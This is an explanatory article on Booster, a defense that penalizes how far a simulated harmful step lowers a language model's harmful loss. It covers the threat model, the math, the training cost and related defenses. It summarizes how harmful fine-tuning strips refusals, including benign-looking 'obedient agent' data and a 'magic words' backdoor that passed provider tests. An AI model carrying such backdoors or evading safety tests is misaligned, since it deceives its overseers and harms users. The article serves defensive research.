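# Penalizing harmful-loss reduction during alignment as a defense against harmful fine-tuning

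## Harmful fine-tuning and defenses built in before it

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model on data that includes harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A few such examples can be enough to weaken the model's refusals, even after extensive safety training. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses since 2023, and one family of them acts before the attack. These defenses simulate a little harmful training while the provider is still teaching the model to refuse, and adjust the model so that real harmful training will have less effect. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version of this idea, which penalizes how far one simulated harmful step would lower the model's loss (its measured error) on harmful answers.

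### Training in brief

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, written w. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training an existing model on prompts paired with example answers, so that the model gives those answers higher probability. A provider can use SFT to teach refusals, and a customer can use it to teach a tone of voice or a classification task.

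The loss is the number that training minimizes. For one example, it is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens in the answer. A token given a probability of 50% adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one given 1% adds about 4.6. Two average losses matter for the defenses. The alignment loss, f(w), is the average loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The harmful loss, h(w), is the average loss on harmful prompts paired with compliant answers. When the harmful loss falls, the model is learning to comply.

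The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, so moving the weights against the gradient lowers the loss, at least for a short distance. One such move is an optimizer step:

w_new = w − η · g

Here g is the gradient, which the training program estimates from a small batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Too low a rate makes training slow, and too high a rate can ruin the model. Most experiments on these defenses use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the learning rate largely determines how far each weight moves in a step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The number of steps is the number of examples divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs.

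Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices, whose product it adds to them. For example, a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, a typical size in a model with seven billion weights, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, LoRA instead trains two matrices, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. The saving appeals to commercial providers. Microsoft's Foundry service, for example, uses LoRA, according to its guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

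### The two-stage service and the discovery of the attack

Most of this research assumes a setting called fine-tuning as a service, which has two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains a model to refuse harmful requests. In the fine-tuning stage, a user uploads a file of examples, the provider fine-tunes the aligned model on it, and the user gets access to the resulting model. The provider runs both stages on its own machines and keeps the weights there.

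The user doesn't have to be malicious. In *Booster*, a slide talk on the method, Huang (2025) gives the example of someone who wants a chatbot that talks like a romantic partner. Most of the conversations the user uploads are about dinner plans, but in one of them the partner recommends keeping $100 that somebody lost on the street. The provider trains the model on that answer along with the rest.

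Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that as few as ten harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's public service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 new harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that got a 5. Fine-tuning on ten examples for five epochs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50. The ten-example attack on Llama used a batch size of ten, so it took five optimizer steps.

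These models are old now, but the result shaped later work, and two of its side findings show why providers can't rely on screening uploads alone. First, examples with nothing objectionable in them can make a model harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten, but after ten epochs of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 87.3%. Second, ordinary data also does some damage. One epoch on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

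Screening works better against openly harmful examples, but how much better depends on the tool. In the 100-example attack, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21% of the answers, while a GPT-4 grader flagged all 100 examples. Most later papers assume that the provider cannot separate harmful uploads from benign ones. This assumption is fair for disguised data but rather pessimistic for openly harmful data.

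### Which providers offer fine-tuning now

OpenAI, which much of this literature names as the typical provider, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organizations that had never used it. From July 2, it also shut out customers who had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, and from January 6, 2027, no existing customer will be able to start a new job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Mistral AI no longer actively supports its fine-tuning API, according to a notice in its *Fine-tuning API (legacy)*. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes the company's newer platform, Forge, on which enterprises and governments can train models for their own needs.

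The large cloud companies still sell fine-tuning, the service that the defenses are meant to protect, even if its most famous instance is closing. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning of its Gemini models, along with tuning on human preferences and on reward scores. In May 2026 Microsoft listed several OpenAI models for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1, as well as open models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, a range of Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

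Customers of these services control more than the data. In 2023 the number of epochs was the only training setting that OpenAI let Qi and colleagues choose. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lets the customer set the number of epochs, the size of the LoRA-style adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate, and Microsoft offers the epochs, the batch size and a similar multiplier. An attacker who never sees the weights can still ask for a longer or more aggressive run, within whatever limits the provider sets. (Microsoft's guide, incidentally, requires at least ten training examples and warns customers that ten are too few to have a noticeable influence on a model's responses. For refusals, Qi and colleagues found otherwise.)

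### Two attackers

An attacker who can only upload data has less control than one who runs the training, because they must rely on the provider's code. The provider picks the optimizer and can cap the settings, mix its own examples into the run, and test the finished model before releasing it. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for this case, in which a user uploads a partly harmful dataset and the provider fine-tunes the model on it.

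An attacker who holds the weights has none of these constraints. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on only harmful examples, update every parameter, try twenty learning rates and keep the best run. If a defense makes the first thousand steps useless, this attacker can run ten thousand, paying only for the extra electricity. Qi and colleagues included people with downloaded weights in their threat model, but assumed that they too would use the vendor's recommended training recipe. That assumption was reasonable for showing that an attack is easy, but it is much too lenient for testing whether a defense is strong. A defense's success against uploaded data is therefore little evidence that it would stop an attacker who has the weights.

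### Where a defense can act

Researchers group the defenses by when they intervene. Alignment-stage defenses change the provider's original safety training, before any user data arrives. Besides Booster, they include Vaccine, which trains the model to keep refusing while the algorithm disturbs its activations, and RepNoise, which pushes the model's representation of harmful text toward random noise.

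Fine-tuning-stage defenses change the training run on the user's data. The simplest one mixes refusals into that data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still far above the original 1.8%. Lisa, a more elaborate method, alternates between training on the user's data and on the provider's safety data, and keeps the weights close to their previous values.

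The third group works on the model after fine-tuning. Antidote, for instance, finds and removes weights that seem responsible for harmful answers. A provider could also test the finished model and withhold it if it fails, but Qi and colleagues found a way around such tests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests that ended in three "magic words" and to refuse requests that lacked them. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on plain harmful instructions and 63.3% when the three words were added.

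The main appeal of defending at the alignment stage is that it adds computation only once, and every later fine-tuning job starts from the same hardened model. A defense that acts during or after fine-tuning adds computation to every job, and a popular service may process a very large number of jobs. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for working at the alignment stage. Alignment-stage defenses also suit open-weight models, because nobody can oblige a person who has downloaded the weights to run a protective training procedure or a repair afterwards. Of the three kinds of defense, only one already built into the weights is included in the download.

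Defenses built in before fine-tuning are inflexible, because the provider has to settle on them before it knows what data the user will bring, how long the user will train or at what learning rate. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) objects that all of these defenses are static and that a large number of steps or a high learning rate may overcome them. It therefore adds a second defense during fine-tuning.

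### The shared test bed

Most papers on alignment-stage defenses use similar tests, so their results are easier to compare than is usual in this field. The setup in Booster is typical. Huang and colleagues start with the pretrained Llama-2-7B, not the chat version that Meta had already trained for safety, and align it themselves using 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Defenses that need examples of compliance get another 5,000 harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. The harmful prompts come from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels.

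The simulated user then uploads n examples, of which a share p is harmful. The defaults are n = 1000 and p = 0.1, which gives 100 harmful examples and 900 benign ones from the user's task. The task is usually SST2 (labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative), but sometimes AGNEWS (sorting news stories by topic), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or AlpacaEval (general instructions). Both stages use LoRA at rank 32 with AdamW.

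| Setting | Alignment stage | User fine-tuning, including the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,000 with refusals | 1,000, of which 100 harmful |
| Batch size | 10 | 10 |
| Epochs | 20 | 20 |
| Optimizer steps | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Learning rate | 5e-4 (0.0005) | 1e-5 (0.00001) |

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe, so lower is safer. Huang and colleagues compute it on 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test set, using a moderation model from the makers of that dataset. Their percentages are not comparable with the harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues, which counts only answers that receive the worst grade from GPT-4. Fine-tuning accuracy is the model's accuracy on the user's own task after fine-tuning. It is measured because a defense could score perfectly on safety by preventing the model from learning anything.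 For AlpacaEval, "accuracy" is ChatGPT's rating of helpfulness. The usual point of comparison is the SFT baseline, a model that went through ordinary supervised alignment with no added defense.

The attack uses a thousand examples in batches of ten, which makes 100 steps per epoch and 2,000 steps over 20 epochs. The average batch contains one harmful example, and the model sees each harmful example 20 times. This is a long attack compared with the five steps that damaged Llama-2-7b-Chat in 2023.

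The test bed's attack is also mild, with a learning rate one-fiftieth of the rate used for alignment. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move. If the rates stay constant, that limit is 0.02 during the attack and 5 during alignment. By this estimate, the attacker can undo at most a small part of the movement from alignment. By comparison, Qi and colleagues attacked Llama at a learning rate of 5e-5, five times the test bed's rate, and updated every parameter.

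The choice of data also helps the defender. The provider trains against harmful examples from the same collection as the attacker's, though the examples themselves differ, so the defense is tested on the kind of attack it was trained to resist. A real attacker might upload a different kind of data, such as the ten obedient-agent examples, which contained no harmful text.

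## The penalty on harmful-loss reduction

Huang and colleagues motivate Booster with a pilot experiment on how harmful training affects an aligned model. They fine-tuned a safety-aligned Llama-2-7B in two separate runs, one on only harmful examples and the other on only SST2, a film-review task. During training, they tracked the harmful score and the harmful loss, measuring the loss on both the harmful examples in the training set and harmful examples the model never saw.

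In the harmful run, the harmful score rose substantially and both losses fell. In the SST2 run, the harmful score barely changed and the harmful loss rose slightly.

The fall in training loss is expected, since training is meant to lower it. The fall on unseen examples is more informative, because it means the model was learning to comply in general rather than memorizing particular answers. A provider can't know which harmful examples a user will upload, so it has to practice on its own, and this defense depends on those examples standing in for the user's.

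The SST2 run is a control, and it shows that extra training doesn't always damage refusals. But it is a rather mild test, because the correct answer in SST2 is always one word, "positive" or "negative". Qi and colleagues found that a single epoch on the varied instructions in Alpaca does make models more harmful.

### From "root cause" to "probable cause"

Huang and colleagues call one training step on harmful data a "harmful perturbation". In the first version of their paper, they wrote that it "should be the root cause" of broken alignment and that they were the first to show this. They still make the claim on their project page. In the abstract of the published version (ICLR 2025), they write only that it "could be a probable cause".

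The later wording is better. A harmful perturbation is, by definition, one step of harmful fine-tuning, so calling it the cause of what harmful fine-tuning does is nearly circular. The pilot doesn't explain why so few steps are enough, or what changes inside the network. Harmful perturbation also can't be the root cause in every case, because Qi and colleagues broke a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten obedient-agent examples that contained nothing harmful.

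In the pilot, steps on harmful data lower the harmful loss, and compliance rises as this loss falls. Booster relies only on this pattern, not on the stronger claim. If a provider can't screen out harmful uploads, fine-tuning will include some harmful steps, and the remaining option is to weaken their effect in advance.

(The small rise in harmful loss during the SST2 run gave them another idea, which they left for future work. A provider might align the model so that training on benign data raises the harmful loss sharply, and so cancels some of the attack. One difficulty is that the provider would have to guess the user's task.)

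### The objective

During the alignment stage, Booster searches for the weights w that minimize

f(w) + λ · [ h(w) − h(w − α · ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

The first term, f(w), is the alignment loss, which on its own gives the SFT baseline.

The part in square brackets is the attenuation penalty. It compares h(w), the harmful loss at the current weights, with the harmful loss after a simulated harmful step, which is a trial move in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest. The gradient of the harmful loss is ∇h(w), and its length, ‖∇h(w)‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the gradient by its length gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and multiplying by the inner step size α gives a move of length α. The minus sign points the move downhill, toward compliance. The algorithm makes this move only to take a measurement, then restores the old weights.

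The penalty weight λ sets how much the simulated drop in harmful loss counts relative to the alignment loss. At Booster's default of λ = 5, reducing that drop by 0.1 lowers the training objective as much as reducing the alignment loss by 0.5.

Suppose the harmful loss is 2.0 and the simulated step lowers it to 1.6. The penalty is then 0.4. If training finds weights where the same step lowers the loss from 2.0 only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.1. The penalty depends only on the size of the drop, so it is also 0.1 if the loss goes from 5.0 to 4.9 or from 0.3 to 0.2, even though a model with a harmful loss of 0.3 may well be answering harmful requests already.

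Early on, Huang and colleagues tried a term that rewarded a high harmful loss after the simulated step, similar to the one in TAR, a defense from about the same time. Training became very unstable. The harmful loss exploded, and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt. This probably happened because the loss grows without bound as a token's probability approaches zero, so the objective can always improve further, even after the model can no longer produce coherent text. Penalizing the difference between the harmful losses before and after the step removes this incentive, because raising both by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged.

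### Why the step has a fixed length

An ordinary gradient step is longer where the gradient is larger. Suppose α is 0.1 and two batches of harmful examples have gradients of length 4 and 0.4. Without the division by ‖∇h‖, the simulated steps would have lengths of 0.4 and 0.04. The drop in loss is roughly the gradient's length times the step's length, so the drops would be about 1.6 and 0.016, a hundredfold difference. With the division, both steps have length 0.1 and the drops are about 0.4 and 0.04, a tenfold difference.

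*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Booster with the embedding-perturbation defense Vaccine. It normalizes the gradient so that the strength of the simulated attack doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and a given step size has much the same effect from one batch to the next.

Normalizing the step also keeps the penalty useful as the gradient shrinks. An unnormalized step reduces harmful loss by an amount that depends on the square of the gradient's length, so the incentive to shrink the gradient fades as the gradient gets small. The incentive fades much less with a fixed-length step, because the reduction is then proportional to the length itself.

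The fixed length also matches how the attacker's optimizer behaves. AdamW rescales its updates, so the attacker's weights move about as far per step when gradients are small as when they are large. A defender can still influence how much the harmful loss falls over a given distance, which the simulated step measures. The match isn't exact because AdamW rescales each weight separately, which changes the direction of the step as well as its length.

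### A charge on the size of the harmful gradient

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives a simpler description of the penalty. Write g for ∇h(w), u for the direction g/‖g‖, and H for the Hessian of h, the matrix that records how each slope changes as each weight changes. The harmful loss after the simulated step is

h(w − αu) = h(w) − α·uᵀg + ½α²·uᵀHu + terms of order α³

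The product uᵀg is the slope along the gradient's own direction, which is ‖g‖. Subtracting the whole expression from h(w) gives

penalty = α‖g‖ − ½α²·uᵀHu + terms of order α³

When α is small, the first term dominates. The penalty is then proportional to the norm of the harmful gradient, and Booster's objective is roughly f(w) + λα‖∇h(w)‖. In this approximation, λ and α affect the objective only through their product, which is 0.5 at the default values of λ = 5 and α = 0.1. They have separate effects once α is large enough for curvature to matter.

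In Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues derive nearly the same penalty from the sharpness of the harmful loss, which they define as the loss at w minus the lowest loss within a fixed distance of w. Finding that lowest point exactly would take a lot of computation, so they estimate it with one normalized gradient step. They note that this gives Booster's formula when the penalty weight is constant. Their derivation shows that the simulated step approximates a worst case, because when α is small, a step straight down the gradient lowers the loss more than any other step of length α.

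If this account is right, training with the penalty should leave a model with small gradients on harmful examples. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a model aligned with their own version of the method by measuring the gradient lengths of individual examples at the start of fine-tuning. Gradients on harmful examples were clearly smaller than in a model with ordinary alignment, and also smaller than the same model's gradients on benign examples. In a mixed batch, the harmful examples would then have little effect on the direction of the weight update. This part of the protection should largely disappear on purely harmful data, because there are no benign gradients to outweigh the harmful ones and AdamW scales small gradients back up.

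The second term of the expansion, −½α²·uᵀHu, corrects for curvature. In a bowl-shaped region, the slope decreases on the way down, so the loss falls less than the initial slope predicts. Because this term is subtracted, the penalty is lower where the loss curves upward more sharply along the step, given equally steep harmful gradients. "Flatness" is therefore a fair description of only the first term.

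Both terms describe the harmful loss only near w. The total fall in harmful loss during an attack can't exceed the distance the weights travel times the largest gradient of the harmful loss along their path, so a guarantee would need that gradient to stay small along the entire path. The penalty makes it small at the starting point and, to some extent, over the first stretch of length α.

That stretch is short compared with a real attack. As a rough estimate, suppose an attacker's LoRA matrices modify two 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, so that the attacker trains about 16.8 million numbers. At the test bed's learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW moves each number by at most about that amount per step, so the whole step is at most about 0.04 long. A simulated step of 0.1 therefore covers the same distance as three real steps of maximum length, or perhaps a few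 dozen if most of the numbers move less than the maximum. The standard attack has 2,000 steps. Only experiments can show whether a small gradient at the start still helps by then, because the answer doesn't follow from the formula.

### A worked example

A toy loss with only two weights shows what the penalty does when nothing opposes it. The example comes from none of the papers. Let the harmful loss be

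h(w₁, w₂) = ½(4w₁² + w₂²)

This function is bowl-shaped and steeper along w₁ than along w₂. Its lowest point, (0, 0), represents a model that complies completely. We start at (1, 1) with α = 0.1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful loss before the step | ½(4 + 1) | 2.5 |
| Gradient | (4w₁, w₂) | (4, 1) |
| Length of the gradient | √17 | 4.123 |
| Direction | (4, 1)/4.123 | (0.970, 0.243) |
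| Weights after the step | (1, 1) − 0.1 × direction | (0.903, 0.976) |
| Harmful loss after the step | ½(4 × 0.903² + 0.976²) | 2.107 |
| Penalty | 2.5 − 2.107 | 0.393 |

The first-order estimate, α‖g‖, is 0.1 × 4.123 = 0.412, which is slightly too high. The curvature along the step, uᵀHu, is 65/17, or about 3.82, so the correction is ½ × 0.01 × 3.82 = 0.019. Subtracting it gives 0.393, which matches the actual reduction apart from rounding because a quadratic has no higher-order terms. The single gradient step also approximates the worst case well here. It lowers the loss by 0.3932, and the largest reduction possible with a step of length 0.1 is 0.3933.

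Suppose training reduces only the penalty, whose gradient at (1, 1) is about (0.386, 0.026). Both entries are positive, so a training step lowers both weights and moves them toward the minimum of the harmful loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights move to (0.807, 0.987). The penalty falls from 0.393 to 0.319, as intended, but mainly because the model is already more harmful. Its harmful loss has fallen from 2.5 to 1.79.

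Further training moves the model in the same direction. Very close to the minimum, the penalty turns negative. At (0.01, 0.01) the harmful loss is almost zero, and a step of fixed length 0.1 overshoots the minimum and raises the loss to about 0.015. The simulated attack now makes the model slightly less compliant, which scores as excellent resistance under the formula.

A model that already complies can satisfy the penalty, so the alignment loss has to be strong enough to preserve the refusals. With an alignment loss of ½[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²], which pulls the weights back toward (1, 1), and λ = 5, the combined objective is lowest near (0.1, 0.5). The harmful loss there is only about 0.17, so the penalty mostly outweighs the alignment loss. If the alignment loss is a hundred times stronger, the lowest point is near (0.98, 1.00) and the harmful loss stays at 2.42.

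Nguyen and colleagues similarly write that, in their own objective, minimizing the harmful loss alone would encourage harmful outputs, and that the alignment loss prevents this by keeping the harmful loss high.

A model can refuse reliably while its harmful loss remains fairly low. A low alignment loss does make compliant openings improbable, because the first word of an answer can't be likely to begin both a refusal and a compliant answer. But it affects the rest of the answer much less, since the harmful loss scores each later token with the compliant opening already in place. If a compliant answer has 200 tokens and each adds 1.5 to the loss, the total is 300. Cutting the first token's probability from 50% to 1% adds only about 3.9. Huang and colleagues did find an unexpectedly low harmful loss in models aligned with Booster.

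The bowl has no region that is both high and flat, so the slope gets gentler only toward the bottom. This makes it a harder case than a real model. A language model has billions of weights, and the defense relies on some setting of them where the model refuses, the harmful loss is high, and the harmful gradient is small.

The loss function doesn't make it easy to find weights at which a model refuses harmful requests and also has a small gradient on harmful text. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the correct token's logit lowers the loss at a rate of one minus that token's probability. The rate is 0.99, close to the maximum, for a harmful token with a probability of 1%, and 0.1 for one with a probability of 90%. When a model firmly refuses, the loss on harmful text is therefore very sensitive to the logits, so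 the gradient with respect to the weights can be small only if changes in the weights have little effect on those logits. Making the harmful text more probable would also shrink the gradient, so the alignment loss has to prevent that.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of optimizing a model for how it behaves after a further training step comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models that learn new tasks quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a method that takes a trial gradient step on each of many tasks, measures the loss after the step, and adjusts the starting weights to lower that loss. Finn and colleagues describe this as training a model "to be easy to fine-tune", and also as making the losses on new tasks as sensitive as possible to the weights, so that small changes to the weights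 bring large improvements.

Like MAML, Booster uses the loss after a gradient step, but only for harmful data and for the opposite purpose. It makes the harmful loss less sensitive to the weights, so that small weight changes reduce it only slightly. Unlike MAML, it also subtracts the loss after the step from the loss before it.

A defense against backdoors from about the same time as Booster uses a similar term. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, that makes a classifier give a label chosen by an attacker. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) showed that image classifiers tend to relearn a backdoor quickly after it is removed. They retrained cleaned models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. For two of the leading removal methods,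 the trigger then worked about 82% and 85% of the time on average. Harmful fine-tuning is much like this, since a few examples bring back behavior that earlier training had seemed to remove.

Min and colleagues' remedy moves the weights a fixed distance toward the original, backdoored model, computes the loss there on triggered images with correct labels, and uses the gradient from that point to update the cleaned model. After the same retraining attack, the trigger worked only about 4% to 5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Because they had the backdoored model, Min and colleagues knew which direction to guard against. An alignment-stage defender has no such model, so Booster estimates the direction from the gradient on sample harmful data. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), which Huang and colleagues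 also cite, applies the same kind of trial move to images instead of weights. It looks for deceptive images that still fool a classifier after a worst-case small change, with the aim of fooling other classifiers too.

The method mathematically closest to this penalty was designed to make ordinary models more accurate. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2022) adds λ‖∇L‖ to a training loss L, because models in flat regions of the loss tend to do better on new data. On CIFAR-100, which is harder than CIFAR-10, the added term cut one network's error rate from 19.0% to 16.0%. In that method, the loss that training reduces is also the loss whose gradient is penalized, so lowering it serves both aims. In Booster they are different losses, and lowering the one whose gradient is penalized means learning to comply with harmful requests.

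Zhao and colleagues also had to solve a computational problem that Booster shares. The gradient of ‖∇L‖ is Hu, where H is the Hessian and u is the gradient's direction, and the Hessian of a large network is too big to compute. They therefore approximate Hu by computing the gradient at two points a short distance r apart along u and dividing the difference by r. If r is too large, the approximation is poor, and if it is too small, the two gradients are almost identical and their difference is unreliable. Booster's training algorithm also uses a difference between two gradients, but its second point lies downhill rather than uphill. Booster's step size α therefore sets both the length of the simulated attack and the distance between the two points.

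## The training algorithm, its cost and its settings

Ordinary alignment computes one gradient for each update of the weights. Booster computes three, because its penalty compares the harmful loss at two points while the provider also teaches the model to refuse. Huang and colleagues describe each update as a short loop, which runs 10,000 times at their default settings:

1. Compute the gradient of the alignment loss, ∇f(w), on a batch of refusal data.
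2. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss, ∇h(w), on a batch of harmful data.
3. Take the simulated harmful step, which shifts the weights to w′ = w − α · ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖.
4. Compute the harmful gradient again at the shifted weights, ∇h(w′), on the same harmful batch.
5. Restore the original weights w.
6. Combine the gradients into d = ∇f(w) + λ · [∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)] and give d to the optimizer, which updates w.

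The two harmful gradients enter the sum with opposite signs. Because the optimizer moves against d, the term ∇h(w) pushes the harmful loss at the current weights down, and the term −∇h(w′) pushes the harmful loss at the shifted weights up. Together they equal the difference between the gradients before and after the simulated step, so they mostly cancel if the gradient changes little over that step of length 0.1. In the two-weight example, the harmful gradient is (4, 1) at the starting point and about (3.61, 0.98) after the step, so the difference is about (0.39, 0.02).

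The penalty measures how much a harmful step reduces the harmful loss. The difference between the two gradients only gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that reduction smaller. Akram and colleagues describe this difference as a measure of how quickly the step reduces the harmful loss, which isn't quite right. On a steep but perfectly straight slope, the gradient is the same at both points, so the difference is zero however fast the loss falls.

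Step 4 has to reuse the harmful batch from step 2. With a new batch, the gradients would differ because the examples differ, and that noise could easily hide the effect of such a short step.

Akram and colleagues subtract the simulated step from the weights and later add it back, which avoids storing a second copy. They run their experiments in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. A step of length 0.1 spread over about 20 million LoRA weights changes a typical one by about 0.00002, which is too small to alter a bfloat16 weight near 0.01. An implementation therefore needs to keep the trainable weights in a more precise format, or rounding will erase part of the simulated step.

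### The term that Booster drops

The update above isn't the exact gradient of the penalty. The direction of the simulated step depends on w, so changing w also turns the step, and the exact gradient includes that effect. In the notation of the Taylor expansion, where g is ∇h(w), u is its direction and H is the Hessian, the chain rule multiplies ∇h(w′) by the matrix

I − (α/‖g‖) · H(I − uuᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and (I − uuᵀ) removes the part of a vector that lies along u. Huang and colleagues replace the whole matrix with I, which treats the direction of the step as fixed. They take this shortcut from work on MAML and related methods, and their reason is the expense of the Hessian. For 16.8 million trainable numbers, the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. (A program can multiply a vector by the Hessian without storing the matrix, but this costs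 roughly as much as one or two further gradients.)

Huang and colleagues don't estimate how much the shortcut loses. The following derivation comes from none of the papers. The shortcut omits this part of the penalty's gradient:

(α/‖g‖) · H(I − uuᵀ)∇h(w′)

This looks proportional to α, but the harmful gradient at the shifted weights is approximately g − αHu. Since g lies entirely along u, the factor (I − uuᵀ) removes it and leaves only the correction. The omitted part is therefore

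−(α²/‖g‖) · H(I − uuᵀ)Hu + higher-order terms

The part Booster keeps, ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′), is approximately αHu. The part it omits is smaller, and the ratio of its size to that of the kept part is roughly α times the curvature divided by the length of the gradient.

The error is so small because the step has a fixed length. With an ordinary step of −αg, the omitted part and the remaining part would each be about αHg. The shortcut would then halve the penalty's gradient, much as if the provider had halved λ.

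Unfortunately, the length of the harmful gradient is in the denominator, and the purpose of the penalty is to reduce that length. The shortcut gets less accurate as the defense succeeds. In the bowl-shaped example, with α = 0.1, the error grows as the weights approach the minimum:

| Weights | Length of harmful gradient | Part Booster keeps | Part it omits | Omitted as share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
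| (1, 1) | 4.12 | (0.388, 0.024) | (−0.002, 0.002) | 0.6% |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.41 | (0.388, 0.024) | (−0.017, 0.017) | 6% |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.04 | (0.388, 0.024) | (−0.166, 0.166) | 60% |

The bowl has the same curvature everywhere, but in a language model the curvature might fall along with the gradient. That could keep the error small, since H appears twice in the omitted term. Huang and colleagues report neither quantity, so it's unclear how accurate their updates are late in training.

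### What happens to the losses during training

Huang and colleagues recorded the alignment loss and the harmful loss throughout the alignment stage. The alignment loss falls almost equally far with and without the penalty, from 1.284 to 0.019 with Booster and to 0.013 in the SFT baseline. The harmful loss rises from 1.582 to 3.920 in the SFT baseline, but only to 1.736 with Booster.

So the model learns the refusals, but its loss on compliant answers barely rises above the original pretrained model's. Huang and colleagues call this "a strange phenomenon" and conjecture that the penalty changes how much learning to refuse affects the harmful loss. The bowl example suggests a simpler reason for at least part of this, which is that keeping the harmful loss low is one way to satisfy the penalty.

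### Time and memory

Three papers measured how much time and memory the extra gradients require. Huang et al. and Nguyen et al. both aligned Llama-2-7B with LoRA. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defense that simulates longer attacks. It compares PATCHER with older methods by training all the weights of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the hours and GPU memory for the alignment stage alone.

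| Method | Llama-2-7B, LoRA, batch of 10 | Llama-2-7B, LoRA, batch of 16 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, all weights, batch of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 0.54 h, 49.33 GB | 1.00 h, 53.68 GB | 1.00 h, 35.03 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.06 h, 50.52 GB | 1.98 h, 54.70 GB | 1.33 h, 35.50 GB |
| Booster | 1.86 h, 57.86 GB | 5.09 h, 64.36 GB | 3.32 h, 54.25 GB |
| RepNoise | 2.69 h, 72.47 GB | – | – |
| Antibody | – | 5.81 h, 64.55 GB | – |
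| TAR | – | – | 2.50 h, 70.57 GB |
| PATCHER | – | – | 2.25 h, 44.05 GB |
| PATCHER, parallel version | – | – | 1.55 h, 90.97 GB |

Computing three gradients instead of one should roughly triple the training time. The measured factors are 3.4, 5.1 and 3.3. Longer text in the harmful batches could explain the excess, since a compliant answer often runs for paragraphs while a refusal may take one sentence. If each of the two gradients on compliant answers takes 1.2 times as long as the one on refusals, the total factor is 3.4. Nguyen and colleagues' factor of 5.1 would require each to take about twice as long.

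Vaccine needs two passes over the alignment batch and takes about twice as long as SFT on the 7B model. Akram and colleagues' combination of Vaccine and Booster needs about four passes.

Huang and colleagues attribute Booster's extra 8.53 GB of memory to three stored gradients and a batch of harmful data. With LoRA, the three gradients take up only about 0.2 GB, since each contains 16.8 million numbers and takes up about 0.07 GB in 32-bit format. Most of the rest probably goes to the intermediate results that the program keeps while it processes the harmful batch. Gradients take up much more memory when the provider trains every weight. Booster then adds 19.2 GB on a model with 1.5 billion weights, about the size of three 32-bit gradients.

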